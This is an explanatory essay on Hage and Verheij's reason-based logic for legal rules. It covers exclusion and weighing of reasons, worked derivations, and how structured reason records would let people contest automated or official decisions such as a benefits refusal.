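# Reason-based logic as a record of why an automated decision was made

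## What is reason-based logic, and what problem does it address?

Reason-based logic is a formal logic for arguments that rest on rules, especially legal rules. If a rule is treated as an ordinary conditional, its conclusion follows whenever its condition holds. In reason-based logic, applying a rule only gives a reason, which is a fact that counts for a conclusion (a reason pro) or against it (a reason con) but does not settle the matter alone. Whether the conclusion follows depends on further premises that state which reasons outweigh which others.

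Suppose an unemployed woman turns down a job, and the benefits office, or a program that decides on its behalf, stops her payments because the job was suitable. *Reason-Based Logic* (Hage and Verheij, 1994) uses the suitability of a job as one of its examples. Similar work and higher pay together are a reason to call the new job suitable, and a long journey is a reason not to. For the woman or an auditor to check the decision, the statement of reasons would have to include these facts, the rule that makes each of them count, and whether each counts for or against suitability. It would also have to include any rule the office set aside, and why, and the judgment that pay and similarity outweigh the journey. A stored account with all these items is a reason record. The woman could then contest a single item, for example by arguing that the journey takes longer than the office assumed, that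 the rule about pay is no longer in force, or that the journey should outweigh pay and similarity. She could not do this if the office's letter contained only the sentence "the job was suitable".

Such a record can justify the refusal by giving reasons that make it acceptable, but an explanation has to tell how the decision came about. An official may have turned the woman down out of irritation and only afterwards looked up the rules, which may still support the refusal. In *Of Reasons*, Hage (1997) distinguishes justifying reasons from explanatory ones and treats explanation as fundamentally causal. He includes explanations by purpose, so wanting an ice cream explains buying one because the wanting helps cause the purchase. Reason-based logic concerns justification, so a correct derivation does not guarantee that the stated rationale is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced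 the decision.

### Why a rule is not a statement

Hage and Verheij start from a short argument: thieves are punishable; John is a thief; therefore John is punishable. In predicate logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", the first premise means that for all x, if x is a thief, then x is punishable. If John stole so long ago that the law no longer permits his prosecution, the conclusion is false. Since the argument is deductively valid, one of its premises must also be false, and since John is a thief, the false premise must be the one about all thieves.

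Yet no lawyer would infer from John's case that theft is no longer punishable. Lawyers can still use the sentence "thieves are punishable" to draw the same inference about the next thief. Hage and Verheij conclude that the sentence is usable because it is valid as a rule, and that a rule can be valid even when the corresponding universal statement is false. A statement about all thieves covers John whether or not anyone does anything, but a rule has consequences for him only if it applies to him. On their account, applying a rule is an act for which one can give reasons.

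Thirty years later Hage (2024), in *How Law's Nature Influences Law's Logic*, restated the point in terms of what rules do. A rule attaches one fact to another. The rule that cars count as vehicles makes every car a vehicle, and another rule gives anyone in traffic at a red light a duty to stop. Rules therefore add facts to the world, whereas descriptions have to fit it. Legislators make and repeal rules, and anyone can count them, so Hage treats them in logic as individuals, like persons or pieces of furniture. An individual cannot serve as a premise, but the statement that a certain rule is valid can, because it is true or false. A reasoner may also derive that statement from others, for instance from the fact that the legislator made the rule. Anyone who checks a reason record can therefore check separately whether the rule was in force and on what grounds.

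Hage also declares classical logic irrelevant to arguments of this kind, which is a stronger claim than he needs. The 1994 version of reason-based logic keeps every inference of predicate logic and adds machinery for rules and reasons.

### Exceptions and hidden conditions

Reasoning with rules is defeasible, which means that new information can force a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion even though none of the earlier information was wrong. For example, the conclusion that John is punishable has to be withdrawn on learning that the time limit has passed. One can try to avoid defeasibility by supposing that the full rule is "thieves are punishable unless too much time has passed, and unless…", which would have no exceptions once every hidden condition was included.

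Hage and Verheij object that this overlooks the burden of proof. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the time limit is still open, because the burden falls on whoever relies on its expiry. Similarly, a party who invokes a contract need not prove that the other side consented freely, as they would have to if free consent were simply another condition of the rule. This objection alone does not refute the idea of hidden conditions. A defender could mark each condition with the party who must prove it, and Hage and Verheij themselves infer only that such conditions would have an exceptional status.

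Their other objection, which they consider more serious, is that nobody can know the hidden conditions in advance. The only way to find them is to go through the cases, real and hypothetical, and note whether the rule applies in each. A judge would therefore need to know the outcome of a case before she could know the rule she was supposed to decide it by. Hage and Verheij anticipate the complaint that this confuses the validity of an argument with the process by which a court reaches its decision. They answer that they want a formal logic for evaluating real arguments, which requires a fairly direct translation between an argument as people make it and its formal version, and that hidden conditions prevent such a translation.

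The objection is strongest where the list of exceptions is open. Where a statute closes the list, a drafter or programmer could write every exception into the condition. Hage and Verheij dislike the result even then, comparing it to stating "birds can fly" with penguins, ostriches and every other flightless species listed as exceptions.

Conversely, a rule can apply even when its condition does not hold. Dutch law used to contain a rule that the sale of a rented house does not end the tenant's contract. Courts applied it by analogy when a house changed hands other than by sale. Some theorists reply that the courts were really applying a broader, unwritten rule, but again, the only way to learn what that rule contains is to look at the cases the courts brought under it.

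Not everyone accepts that rules themselves are defeasible. In the essay collection *The Logic of Legal Requirements* (2012), Frederick Schauer locates defeasibility in how a decision-making system chooses to treat its rules, and Jorge Rodríguez concludes on conceptual grounds that rules cannot be defeasible. Schauer's position is closer to reason-based logic than it sounds, because Hage and Verheij put the exception about the time limit in a premise separate from the rule about theft. An office that adopts no such premises and recognises no reasons against applying its rules will apply them strictly, which the logic permits. Hage also qualifies his side of the dispute in *Law and Defeasibility*, where he distinguishes five kinds of defeasibility and holds that the one at work in legal reasoning is the defeat of justifications. He considers a non-monotonic logic, in which an added premise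 can remove a conclusion, the natural way to model this, though not a necessary one.

### Collecting reasons, then weighing them

If a rule established its conclusion whenever it applied, two applicable rules with opposite conclusions would produce a contradiction. Reasons for and against a conclusion, however, can both hold without contradiction. For example, there can be reasons to call the woman's new job suitable and reasons not to. Hage and Verheij therefore derive a conclusion in two steps. The reasoner first collects all the reasons for and against the conclusion, then weighs the two sets against each other.

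To weigh reasons for a conclusion against reasons against it, the reasoner needs a weighing statement, which is a premise that one set of reasons outweighs the other for that conclusion. If the benefits office has no such premise, it can't use the logic to derive a conclusion about the job either way. When all the reasons point the same way, the reasoner doesn't need this premise, because one or more reasons always outweigh none.

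Some facts are excluded before reasons are weighed. Verheij (1996), in the dissertation chapter *Reason-Based Logic*, illustrates this with a couple who plan a picnic. The national television forecast predicts rain, but it is bad at predicting the weather in their district. Its poor local record is an exclusionary reason, a fact that makes a rule inapplicable although its condition holds, so the forecast gives them no reason to expect rain. Then the man's father, a farmer for more than twenty years, says that it will rain, but the next morning the sky is cloudless. His prediction and the clear sky are conflicting reasons, and the couple decide that what they see is the stronger one.

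A reason can be outweighed by other reasons, or it can be excluded so that it doesn't count at all. Philosophers outside law draw the same distinction. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, describe someone who hears from Eric that Tweety is a bird and then learns that Eric cannot tell birds from other things. This takes away her reason to think that Tweety is a bird without giving her a stronger reason to think that it isn't. Nair and Horty take examples like this to show that a model of reasons needs more than weighing. A reason record also needs to show whether a fact was excluded or outweighed, because someone disputing the decision has to argue either that an excluded fact should have counted or that an outweighed one should have counted for more.

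### Rules and principles

Lawyers are familiar with weighing, though many of them would confine it to principles. Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, distinguished sharply between rules and principles. He held that rules are all-or-nothing. If the law requires three witnesses to a will, a will with two is invalid and there is nothing to weigh. Principles, such as the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong, have weight and can conflict in a single case. Dworkin regarded this as a logical difference. Verheij (1996), in *Reason-Based Logic and law*, contrasts him with the Dutch legal theorist Arend Soeteman, who could find no difference in logical structure between rules and principles.

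Hage and Verheij agree with Soeteman, and offer an explanation of why rules and principles nevertheless look so different. Both yield reasons, but a rule of law, when it applies, also yields exclusionary reasons against the rules that conflict with it. Those rules then contribute no reasons, so only one reason is left, and its conclusion follows as if the rule had worked absolutely.

They test this with the example of a religious procession. A constitution gives everybody the right to practise religious duties, and a town forbids processions on working days to keep traffic moving. If both provisions are rules, applying the constitution excludes the town's ban because the constitution is the higher law, and the procession may go ahead. If the constitution states only a general principle, the town's rule most probably excludes that principle, especially if the town took account of religious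 freedom by allowing processions on other days. If the town has made no rule, freedom of religion and the free flow of traffic are both principles. Neither excludes the other, so somebody has to weigh them.

Verheij uses the rule about the rented house to explain why exclusion makes sense. When making the rule, the legislator already weighed the principle that people should enjoy their homes undisturbed and the principle that a contract binds only those who made it. A court that applied the rule and then weighed these principles again would count them twice.

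On this view, rules and principles are the ends of a spectrum, a claim that Verheij, Hage and van den Herik later developed in the journal article *An integrated view on rules and principles* (1998). The more rivals a rule excludes, the more it resembles Dworkin's rules. A follower of Dworkin could answer that this power to exclude is the logical difference he had in mind. That answer would be stronger if a rule always excluded either all its rivals or none, but Hage and Verheij think that applying a rule may exclude only some of them. Their 1994 paper does not discuss when this happens, so its case for the middle of the spectrum rests more on what the logic can represent than on examples from legal practice. It is clearer that the label "rule" or "principle" does not settle which rivals a provision excludes, so a reason record has to state this for each rule.

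### Origins of the logic

Hage began the work in 1991 and Verheij joined him in 1992, according to the project page *Reason-Based Logic*. Hage's first paper, "Monological reason based reasoning", heads Verheij's list *Papers on Reason-Based Logic and related subjects* (1996). The list also names a sponsor, a Dutch foundation set up to raise expertise in knowledge-based systems and pass it on to business, so computer applications were part of the setting from early on. Hage, Verheij and Lodder, in *Reason Based Logic* (1993), already treated rules as individuals and hoped that the logic would suit rule-guided reasoning outside law. The joint paper of 1994 contains the earliest full version that Verheij considers formally satisfactory. Verheij's dissertation followed in 1996, and Hage published two books, *Reasoning with Rules* (1997) and *Studies in Legal Logic* (2005).

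Verheij acknowledges that reason-based logic draws on earlier philosophers. Its rules correspond to what Stephen Toulmin called warrants, which are general licences to infer a claim from data. The exclusionary reason comes from Joseph Raz, who used the term for a reason not to act for some other reason. Hage and Verheij adapted it to mean a reason that makes a rule inapplicable. Verheij refers to the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess for the weighing of reasons.

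### Relativised weighing

In the 1996 version, Verheij defines what follows from a theory, meaning a given set of premises, relative to a guess set, which is an advance guess at everything that follows from those premises. He needs the guess because a reasoner can safely conclude that one side outweighs the other only if no opposing reason has been left out of the weighing.

Weighing can be called "relativised" when its result holds only for a named conclusion, the listed sets of reasons and the assumed set of derivable sentences. In the benefits case, the office's premise that pay and similarity outweigh the journey applies to whether the job is suitable, not to whether the woman is qualified to do it. If she now shows that the work would damage her health, the set of reasons against suitability changes, and the old premise does not cover how journey and health together compare with pay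 and similarity. If the health risk already follows from the office's own premises but is missing from the assumed set, the office will find the job suitable on the basis of a wrong assumption about what is derivable.

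## How are reasons for and against a conclusion derived?

Before the benefits office can weigh a long journey against higher pay, it has to establish that each of these facts is a reason. In reason-based logic this takes a separate derivation, which starts from facts and valid rules and ends with sentences stating that a fact is a reason for or against a conclusion. The steps below follow the 1994 paper by Hage and Verheij, with changes from other versions where they matter.

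### Naming sentences and rules

A sentence of predicate logic combines a predicate with names of the things it is about, as in `Thief(peter)`. Such a sentence cannot express that Peter's theft is a reason to punish him, because expressing a theft or a punishment requires a whole sentence, and a predicate takes only names. Hage and Verheij therefore give every sentence a name, written as the sentence in lowercase. `Thief(peter)` asserts that Peter is a thief, whereas `thief(peter)` refers to that state of affairs without asserting it.

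Rules have names too. The term `rule(theft, thief(x), ought(punished(x)))` refers to a rule labelled "theft". Its condition is that someone is a thief, and its conclusion is that this person ought to be punished. Writing the term down asserts nothing, just as writing "Peter" asserts nothing about Peter. To assert something about a rule or a reason, one needs a predicate:

- `Valid(rule(theft))` means that the rule is in force, so that a reasoner may use it.
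- `Excluded(rule(theft))` means that something makes the rule inapplicable, even if its condition holds.
- `Applicable(rule(theft), thief(peter), ought(punished(peter)))` means that Peter's theft meets the condition and nothing excludes the rule.
- `Applies`, with the same three entries, means that the rule actually takes effect in Peter's case.
- `Reason(thief(peter), ought(punished(peter)), pro)` means that the theft counts for the conclusion that Peter ought to be punished. With `con` in the last place, it would count against.

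Another predicate, `Outweighs`, compares sets of reasons. `Applicable` and `Applies` are easy to confuse. If a rule is applicable, there is a reason to apply it, but there may be stronger reasons not to.

Validity and exclusion are ordinary predicates, so they can occur inside rules. The conclusion of one rule can be that another rule is valid or excluded. Exceptions, conflict rules and legislation all use this, but it also allows someone to write a rule that excludes itself.

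### The rules of inference

Hage and Verheij state as follows what one may derive from a theory:

- R1: One may derive whatever follows by predicate logic from the theory or from sentences already derived.
- R2: Given a valid rule and facts that meet its condition, one may derive that the rule is applicable on the basis of those facts, provided that one cannot derive that the rule is excluded.
- R3: From the applicability of a rule, one may derive that the facts meeting its condition are a reason to apply it.
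- R4: If a rule applies, the same facts are a reason for its conclusion. If the conclusion is a negation, they are a reason against the sentence that it negates.

Another rule, R5, takes all the derivable reasons on both sides of a question and yields a conclusion if one side outweighs the other.

A rule's condition may list alternatives. Suppose a rule forbids sleeping or camping in a station. If someone camps there, only the camping becomes a reason under R2, so the record shows which part of the condition the decision relied on.

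The 1994 wording of R3 covers only rules whose conclusions are not negations, but several of the paper's examples need it for negated conclusions too. Verheij and colleagues later stated the principle without this restriction.

Hage and Verheij, writing with Lodder in 1993, compared rules to laws of nature to explain why R4 yields only a reason, not a conclusion. A law of nature gives one of the forces on a body, but nobody can use that force alone to predict how the body will move unless no other forces act on it. Similarly, the rule about theft gives a reason to punish Peter for his theft, but other facts may be reasons not to punish him.

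### Peter the thief, line by line

Suppose the theory contains only two premises, that the rule about theft is valid and that Peter is a thief. The conclusion that he ought to be punished then takes seven further lines:

1. `Valid(rule(theft, thief(x), ought(punished(x))))` is a premise.
2. `Thief(peter)` is a premise.
3. `Applicable(rule(theft), thief(peter), ought(punished(peter)))` follows by R2, because one cannot derive that the rule is excluded.
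4. `Reason(thief(peter), applies(rule(theft), thief(peter), ought(punished(peter))), pro)` follows by R3. Peter's theft is a reason to apply the rule.
5. `Outweighs({thief(peter)}, { }, applies(rule(theft), thief(peter), ought(punished(peter))))` holds because any reason outweighs an empty set of reasons.
6. `Applies(rule(theft), thief(peter), ought(punished(peter)))` follows by R5, because there is no reason against applying the rule.
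7. `Reason(thief(peter), ought(punished(peter)), pro)` follows by R4. Peter's theft is now a reason to punish him.
8. `Outweighs({thief(peter)}, { }, ought(punished(peter)))` holds for the same reason as line 5.
9. `Ought(punished(peter))` follows by R5, because there is no reason against punishing Peter.

The same conclusion takes one step in predicate logic. Most of the extra lines come from reason-based logic treating the application of the rule as a separate question with its own reasons, so reasons are weighed once for the application and once for the punishment. Both weighings are trivial in Peter's case, and the extra lines are useful only when something goes wrong.

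Line 3 depends on the absence of an exclusion, line 6 on the absence of a reason against applying the rule, and line 9 on the absence of a reason against punishing Peter. *Reason-Based Logic and law* lists the same three absences as "normality assumptions" in a parallel derivation about a drunk driver. These assumptions are weaker than proofs, because they require only that nobody can derive from the theory that Peter's case is exceptional. Nobody has shown, for example, that the time limit for prosecuting him is still open.

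An earlier, stricter version of the logic, set out in Verheij's *Reason Based Logic in Law* (1995), required a reasoner to establish whether each rule bearing on the conclusion was applicable. His example is Pat, a sixteen-year-old shoplifter whom a judge lets off because it is her first offence. Since there was also a rule about punishing people who injure others, one could derive that Pat should go unpunished only if one knew that she had injured nobody. Verheij found this too demanding and wrote a small program in Prolog, a logic programming language, that treated a rule as inapplicable whenever it could not derive that the rule was applicable. R2 similarly presumes that nothing excludes a rule.

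The concession matches how courts and offices work, since they do not rule out every conceivable exception before deciding. But it makes a record harder to check. Line 4 follows from line 3 alone, so a reader can verify it by comparing the two. To verify line 3, the reader has to know that nothing in the whole theory leads to an exclusion.

### Excluding a rule

John's case needs one more rule because his theft happened too long ago to prosecute. Under this rule, if the time limit has passed, the rule "thieves are punishable" is excluded. The derivation follows the same steps as in Peter's case. The new rule's condition holds, nothing excludes it and nothing counts against applying it, so the lapse of time is an unopposed reason for the exclusion, and the exclusion follows. R2 can then no longer be used to derive that the rule about thieves is applicable. There is therefore no reason to apply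 that rule, and John's theft does not become a reason to call him punishable.

These premises only remove the support for concluding that John is punishable, without establishing that he is *not*. To record a finding that he is not punishable, an office needs a rule that makes the lapse of time a reason against punishability. Hage and Verheij's informal wording, that nobody is punishable once the time limit has passed, suggests such a rule, but their formal version contains only the exclusion.

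An exclusion can have exceptions. Verheij gives the example of war crimes, which stay punishable however long ago they happened. A rule about war crimes keeps the rule about time limits from applying, so the original rule about punishment applies again. A drafter can add this exception without changing either of the other two rules.

The 1994 treatment of exclusion has a flaw that matters for records covering more than one person. `Excluded` takes only the name of a rule, so an exclusion switches off the rule for everybody in the theory. If the theory also described Mary, who stole something last week, the lapse of time in John's case would exclude the rule for her too. In the version that Verheij and colleagues use, the predicate also names the fact and the conclusion concerned, so the exclusion covers only John's theft and the rule remains available for Mary's.

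A drafter sometimes wants a wide exclusion. *Reason-Based Logic and law* includes a single premise that excludes every rule based on the Dutch penal code when a case arises outside the Netherlands. The formal version, like the penal code itself, therefore does not need to repeat this limit in each article.

### When conflict rules conflict

The religious procession is more complicated, because there are grounds for excluding each of the two provisions. Lawyers have general rules for conflicts between laws: superior law prevails over inferior, specific over general, and later over earlier. Hage and Verheij write each of these as a rule whose conclusion is that one provision prevails over another. Under a further rule, a provision is excluded if another prevails over it.

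The constitution's guarantee of religious freedom is superior to the town's traffic regulation, but the regulation is more specific because it concerns processions on weekdays. Superiority is a reason for the guarantee to prevail, and specificity is a reason for the regulation to prevail. Hage and Verheij add a premise that superiority outweighs specificity on this question. The guarantee therefore prevails and the regulation is excluded, so the procession may go ahead because its religious character is the only reason left.

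This derivation weighs facts about the provisions, namely their rank and specificity, to determine which provision prevails. It does not weigh religious freedom against the flow of traffic, so evidence of a traffic jam would be irrelevant. To challenge the outcome, the organisers or the town would have to dispute the facts about the provisions or the premise that ranks those facts.

The printed example is a sketch, and its derivation does not quite work. The conflict rules apply only if the two provisions conflict, and no premise states that they do. "The guarantee prevails over the regulation" and "the regulation prevails over the guarantee" are also separate sentences, and nothing in the logic makes a reason for one a reason against the other. Without that link, both sentences follow unopposed, both provisions are excluded, and no reason remains to permit or forbid the procession. Hage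 and Verheij notice this and supply a linking scheme in a footnote. The premise that ranks superiority above specificity would also need rewording to match exactly the reasons the rules produce, because those reasons include the fact that the provisions conflict. These repairs are easy, but a program that checked the record would reject it until someone made them.

A more substantive problem is that the 1994 rule about prevailing provisions does not require the prevailing provision to apply to the case at hand. Once the constitution prevails, it excludes the town's regulation altogether, so even a carnival parade with no religious purpose could march on a weekday. *Reason-Based Logic and law* adds the condition that the prevailing provision excludes the other only if it applies itself, so the carnival remains subject to the town's ban.

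### Reasons against applying a rule

Sometimes a rule's condition holds and nothing excludes the rule, but applying it would still be a mistake. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train falls asleep sitting upright. Another man settles down for the night with a blanket, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the statute applies only to the passenger, even though it was meant to keep out people like the man with the blanket. Fuller used the example to challenge H. L. A. Hart's view that the words in a rule have a core of settled meaning, which a judge can apply without considering the rule's purpose.

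In Hage and Verheij's variation of the example, the passenger is an old lady who has come to meet a friend and dozes off because the evening train is late. Her sleep meets the condition of the prohibition, and nothing excludes it, so the prohibition is applicable, and by R3 her sleep is a reason to apply it. The theory also contains a rule that if applying a rule would go against its purpose, this is a reason not to apply it. The purpose of the prohibition is to stop tramps from spending the night in the station, and fining the old lady would not serve it. If a further premise states that this reason against applying the prohibition outweighs her sleep, it follows that the prohibition does not apply, so her sleep does not become a reason to conclude that what she did was forbidden.

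Without that last premise, one could derive neither that the prohibition applies nor that it doesn't. R4 would still produce no reason against her, and on these premises she would not be fined. A record should distinguish the two cases, because with the premise the office has judged that purpose matters more here, while without it the office has left the question open.

Fuller suggests instead that a judge might read the word "sleep" in the statute as something like settling down to spend the night. On that reading the old lady does not meet the condition, so the question of whether to apply the rule never arises. Both approaches spare her, but Hage and Verheij's makes the decision easier to check. Their record shows explicitly that she slept and that the office declined to apply the rule, whereas a generous interpretation of "sleep" could hide the same judgment.

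### Why exclusion needs no weighing

An exclusion takes effect in R2, before R3 has produced any reason to apply the rule. Once the time limit has passed, John's theft is not even a weak reason to apply the rule about thieves, so there is nothing to weigh against the lapse of time. A reason against applying the rule takes effect after R3. By then the old lady's sleep already counts in favour of applying the prohibition, so someone has to decide which reason is stronger.

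The formal difference corresponds to a difference between the cases. The law already specifies what happens when a time limit expires, but Hage and Verheij hold that there is no standard outcome when applying a rule would not serve its purpose. The rule may still apply where people need to be able to predict how officials will act, while the purpose may prevail where fairness matters more.

Exclusion and weighing are less distinct than this suggests. Whether a rule is excluded can depend on weighing, as in the procession case, where rank competed with specificity. The exclusion operates without further comparison only after that question is settled. Verheij's 1995 paper has no separate device for exclusion. It treats an exception as a reason against the applicability of a rule, and uses a stock premise that exceptions always outweigh the fact that the rule's condition holds. One could therefore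 regard exclusion as weighing with a fixed result. With a separate predicate for exclusion, the drafter doesn't have to write that premise, and the reader can see that nobody made a judgment about this particular case.

Exclusion can also remove too much. For example, the Dutch rule that a tenancy survives the sale of the house excludes the principle of protecting residents. Henry Prakken, another researcher on legal logic, pointed out that a consideration the legislator never thought of can still count against the rule, while the principle of protecting residents stays excluded and cannot be weighed against it. Verheij and colleagues concede that this is not always desirable and leave it for further study.

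Reasons against applying a rule have the opposite weakness, because the logic doesn't limit what they can be. In Verheij's picnic story, a couple drive off under a clear sky and then hear on local radio, which they know to be reliable, that it will rain before noon. They decline to conclude that it will rain because that would spoil their trip. Verheij calls this only seemingly irrational, since they do have a reason not to apply the rule. But their reason has no bearing on whether it will rain. An official could similarly enter "applying this rule would mean too much paperwork" as a reason against applying it, add a premise that this reason prevails, and produce a formally correct derivation. The excuse would still be in the record, where the person affected could challenge it.

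### Deriving that a rule is valid

The validity of a rule, which every derivation so far has taken as a premise, can also be a conclusion. Hage and Verheij give a rule called "legislation", whose condition is that the legislator has adopted a rule and whose conclusion is that the adopted rule is valid. If the legislator adopted a statutory rule, the adoption is a reason for that rule's validity. If nothing counts against its validity, the validity follows by the same steps as Peter's punishment.

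The woman who lost her benefits could use this derivation to dispute the rule about pay. She could deny that the legislator adopted the rule, or argue that some other fact counts against its validity. She could also question the "legislation" rule, which gives the legislator its power to make rules. That rule must be valid too, and the office must either derive its validity or assume it as a premise. However far back the office traces its rules, it must assume that at least one is valid.

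A rule can also be valid on grounds other than adoption. *Reason-Based Logic and law* considers a rented house that the owner gives away. The Dutch rule about sales does not cover gifts, so a judge might argue for a parallel rule that does. One reason to regard the new rule as valid is that continuing the tenancy protects the residents, and a reason against is that the new owner never signed the contract. If the first reason outweighs the second, the judge may use the new rule.

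*Reason-Based Logic and law* uses `Valid` to mean that people accept a rule as a basis for arguments, not that a legislature enacted it. This answers the objection that a judge who derives a valid rule by balancing reasons is legislating. However, the statement that a rule is valid does not show whether the rule came from a statute or from a judge's own balancing, so a record should also include the derivation of that statement.

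### From valid rules to applied rules

Hage and Verheij picture the process as a filter. It starts with all the valid rules whose conclusions support or oppose the conclusion in question and keeps those whose conditions hold in the case. Of these, the rules that nothing excludes are applicable. Only some applicable rules apply, and only those produce reasons for the final weighing.

Verheij later changed the last part of this account, because a rule can apply without being applicable. He returns to the house that the owner gave away, but this time the judge applies the original rule about sales by analogy instead of arguing for a new one. The rule's condition does not hold, so R3 gives no reason to apply it. Protecting the residents can still be a reason to apply it, and if that reason prevails, the rule applies. Similarly, in his 1995 paper Verheij lets a judge extend the ban on sleeping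 in stations to Fuller's man with the blanket, who evidently intends to sleep there, because the ban's purpose outweighs the fact that its condition does not hold.

In the formal version of the house example, the sale of the house becomes the reason for continuing the tenancy, although no sale took place. This happens because a rule's condition becomes a reason for its conclusion whenever the rule applies. A record that contained only the final reasons would cite an event that never happened, so the record also has to state that the judge applied the rule by analogy, and why.

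The benefits office adds to the record at each stage of the filter. It first lists the valid rules about suitable work and the source of each rule's validity, then the facts that meet the rules' conditions. For each of these rules, it notes any exclusion and the ground for it. Finally, it states any reasons against applying the remaining rules and whether those reasons prevailed. If the office decided at this last stage not to apply the rule about long journeys, perhaps because it thought the rule's purpose did not extend to people who can work from home, the journey will not appear among the reasons for and against suitability. The woman can find out why only if the office kept this part of the record.

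## How do weighing statements settle a conflict between reasons?

If the benefits office applies its rule about long journeys, the journey is a reason against calling the new job suitable. The office then needs a weighing statement to compare that reason with the reasons for calling the job suitable, which are similar work and higher pay.

### Outweighing without numbers

Hage and Verheij write weighing statements with the predicate `Outweighs`. It has three entries: the set of reasons that prevails, the set it prevails over, and the conclusion they bear on. The office's premise would look like this:

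`Outweighs({similar_work(job) & higher_pay(job)}, {long_journey(job)}, suitable(job))`

The first set has only one member, because a single rule makes similar work and higher pay count together.

To use a weighing statement under the inference rule R5, the reasoner gathers all the derivable reasons for a conclusion (the pros) into one set and all the derivable reasons against it (the cons) into another. If the theory implies that the pros outweigh the cons, the reasoner may derive the conclusion. If it implies that the cons outweigh the pros, the reasoner may derive the conclusion's negation. Otherwise, R5 permits neither derivation.

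The logic itself supplies weighing statements only for cases where all the reasons are on one side. Under axiom A6, any non-empty set of reasons outweighs the empty set, so a single unopposed reason is enough, however weak it is. The derivation of Peter's punishment used this axiom twice. All other weighing statements have to come from the domain theory, which is the set of premises for a subject area such as benefits law.

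Weighing statements let the office compare reasons without putting numbers on them. The office decides whether this journey matters more than this pay and this similarity, but it need not decide how much money an hour of travel is worth. This suits legal decisions, in which judges often compare considerations they could not measure. The disadvantage is that one comparison implies little about the next. With numbers, the office could add up any new combination of reasons, but with weighing statements it may need a new premise for each combination.

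The 1994 version allows a drafter to state by mistake both that the pros outweigh the cons and that the cons outweigh the pros. Once the reasons themselves are derivable, R5 then produces both a conclusion and its negation. In 1996, Verheij added an axiom that two sets of reasons cannot outweigh each other. The two statements now contradict each other directly, so the mistake can be detected before a case arises in which the reasons hold.

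This axiom allows for cases where neither set outweighs the other. Nair and Horty argue that such cases exist. One of their examples is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose during the war between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, and whose reasons seem impossible to compare. In another, someone has carelessly promised a private dinner on the same evening to each of two identical twins, so the reasons can be compared but are equally strong. In reason-based logic, no conclusion follows in either case. An office can also state that neither set outweighs the other, so that a reader can tell a considered tie from an oversight.

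### A thief with a difficult youth

Peter's theft led to the conclusion that he ought to be punished because there was no reason against that conclusion. Hage and Verheij now add the premises that Peter had a difficult youth and that a valid rule makes a difficult youth count against punishment. The theory then implies that his theft is a reason for concluding that he ought to be punished and that his difficult youth is a reason against it.

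A6 no longer helps, because neither set is empty. The conclusion that Peter ought to be punished therefore disappears, but its negation does not follow either. To settle the matter, Hage and Verheij add a weighing statement:

`Outweighs({had_difficult_youth(x)}, {thief(x)}, ought(punished(x)))`

R5 now yields `~Ought(punished(peter))`, where `~` stands for "not". This means only that there is no obligation to punish Peter. An obligation to leave him unpunished would require a different rule.

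The variable `x` makes the weighing statement cover every thief with a difficult youth, as long as no other reasons are involved. A judge who wanted to decide only Peter's case could write his name in place of `x`. An auditor can therefore tell from the form of the statement whether the judge has also committed herself to treating the next such thief the same way.

### Reasons about weight

A weighing statement can itself be the conclusion of an argument. Hage and Verheij describe a real case in which a small supermarket had to dismiss one of two employees, Mary or Richard, for financial reasons. Mary had worked there longer, which was a reason to dismiss Richard. But Richard had better qualifications for the job, which was a reason to keep him. The judge found that Mary was still sufficiently qualified, so Richard's better qualifications did not count for much and her longer service outweighed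 them.

In the formal version, Mary's suitability is a reason for the weighing statement that her longer service outweighs Richard's better papers. Nothing counts against this statement, so it follows by A6 and R5. The reasoner then uses R5 again with this weighing statement and concludes that Richard is the one to dismiss.

Listing Mary's suitability among the reasons for dismissing Richard would be a mistake. If the two had started on the same day and had equally good papers, her suitability would be the only reason bearing on his dismissal, and by A6 he would have to be dismissed simply because she could do her job. By the same logic, his suitability would be a reason to dismiss her.

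Because the weighing statement is derived separately, Richard can also see what to contest. If he proves that Mary is not up to the job, the weighing statement loses its only support, and his dismissal no longer follows. To establish that he should stay, he would need the further premise that his papers outweigh her longer service.

Nair and Horty describe similar cases outside law. Eric and Susan see Tweety from a distance, and Eric says it is a bird while Susan says it isn't. If Eric has poor eyesight, his statement still counts, but for less. If Susan's eyesight is especially good, hers counts for more. Nair and Horty use these cases to argue against the view that reasons interact only by weighing. In reason-based logic, facts about eyesight can be reasons for a weighing statement, as Mary's suitability is, so weighing can account for these cases if it also applies to statements about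 weight.

Reasons about weight can also conflict, and the reasoner then needs another weighing statement to settle that conflict. This regress ends when all the reasons support the same conclusion or the theory contains the required statement as a premise. In the supermarket case, it ends after one step. A past decision can also be a reason to weigh the same considerations the same way again.

### Ranking rules instead of reasons

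Many other logics settle conflicts by ranking rules. One influential family starts from the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980. A default is a rule whose conclusion a reasoner may add if it is consistent with everything else she accepts. Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, illustrates a conflict between defaults with Reiter's example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One default says that Quakers are pacifists, and another that Republicans are not. Applying either default blocks the other, so there are two possible sets of conclusions. A "credulous" reasoner may choose either set, whereas a "sceptical" one accepts only the conclusions they share. If the default about Quakers ranks above the one about Republicans, only the set in which Nixon is a pacifist remains.

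Horty built a theory of reasons on this logic, first in the article *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and then in the 2012 book. He treats the premise of a default as the reason, so Nixon's being a Quaker is a reason to think he is a pacifist. The ranking of the defaults determines which reason is stronger, and his reasoners can also derive that ranking from other defaults.

Brewka's *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic* (1994) had already made rankings open to argument. In his method, each possible set of conclusions may include statements about which defaults have priority. He discards a set if no ranking consistent with those statements could have produced it. Someone using Brewka's or Horty's method could therefore represent the supermarket judge's finding as an argument about priority, so reasoning about relative strength is not unique to reason-based logic.

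Reiter's logic and reason-based logic often agree on the outcome. Suppose Peter is a murderer who had a difficult youth. He ought to be punished in Reiter's logic if the rule about punishing murderers ranks above the rule about difficult youths, and in reason-based logic if the murder outweighs the difficult youth. But only one of the two rules takes effect in Reiter's logic, because their conclusions contradict each other. In reason-based logic both rules apply, and we can still derive that Peter's difficult youth counts against punishment even though the murder outweighs it. Peter's lawyer can therefore see from the record that the court considered Peter's difficult youth.

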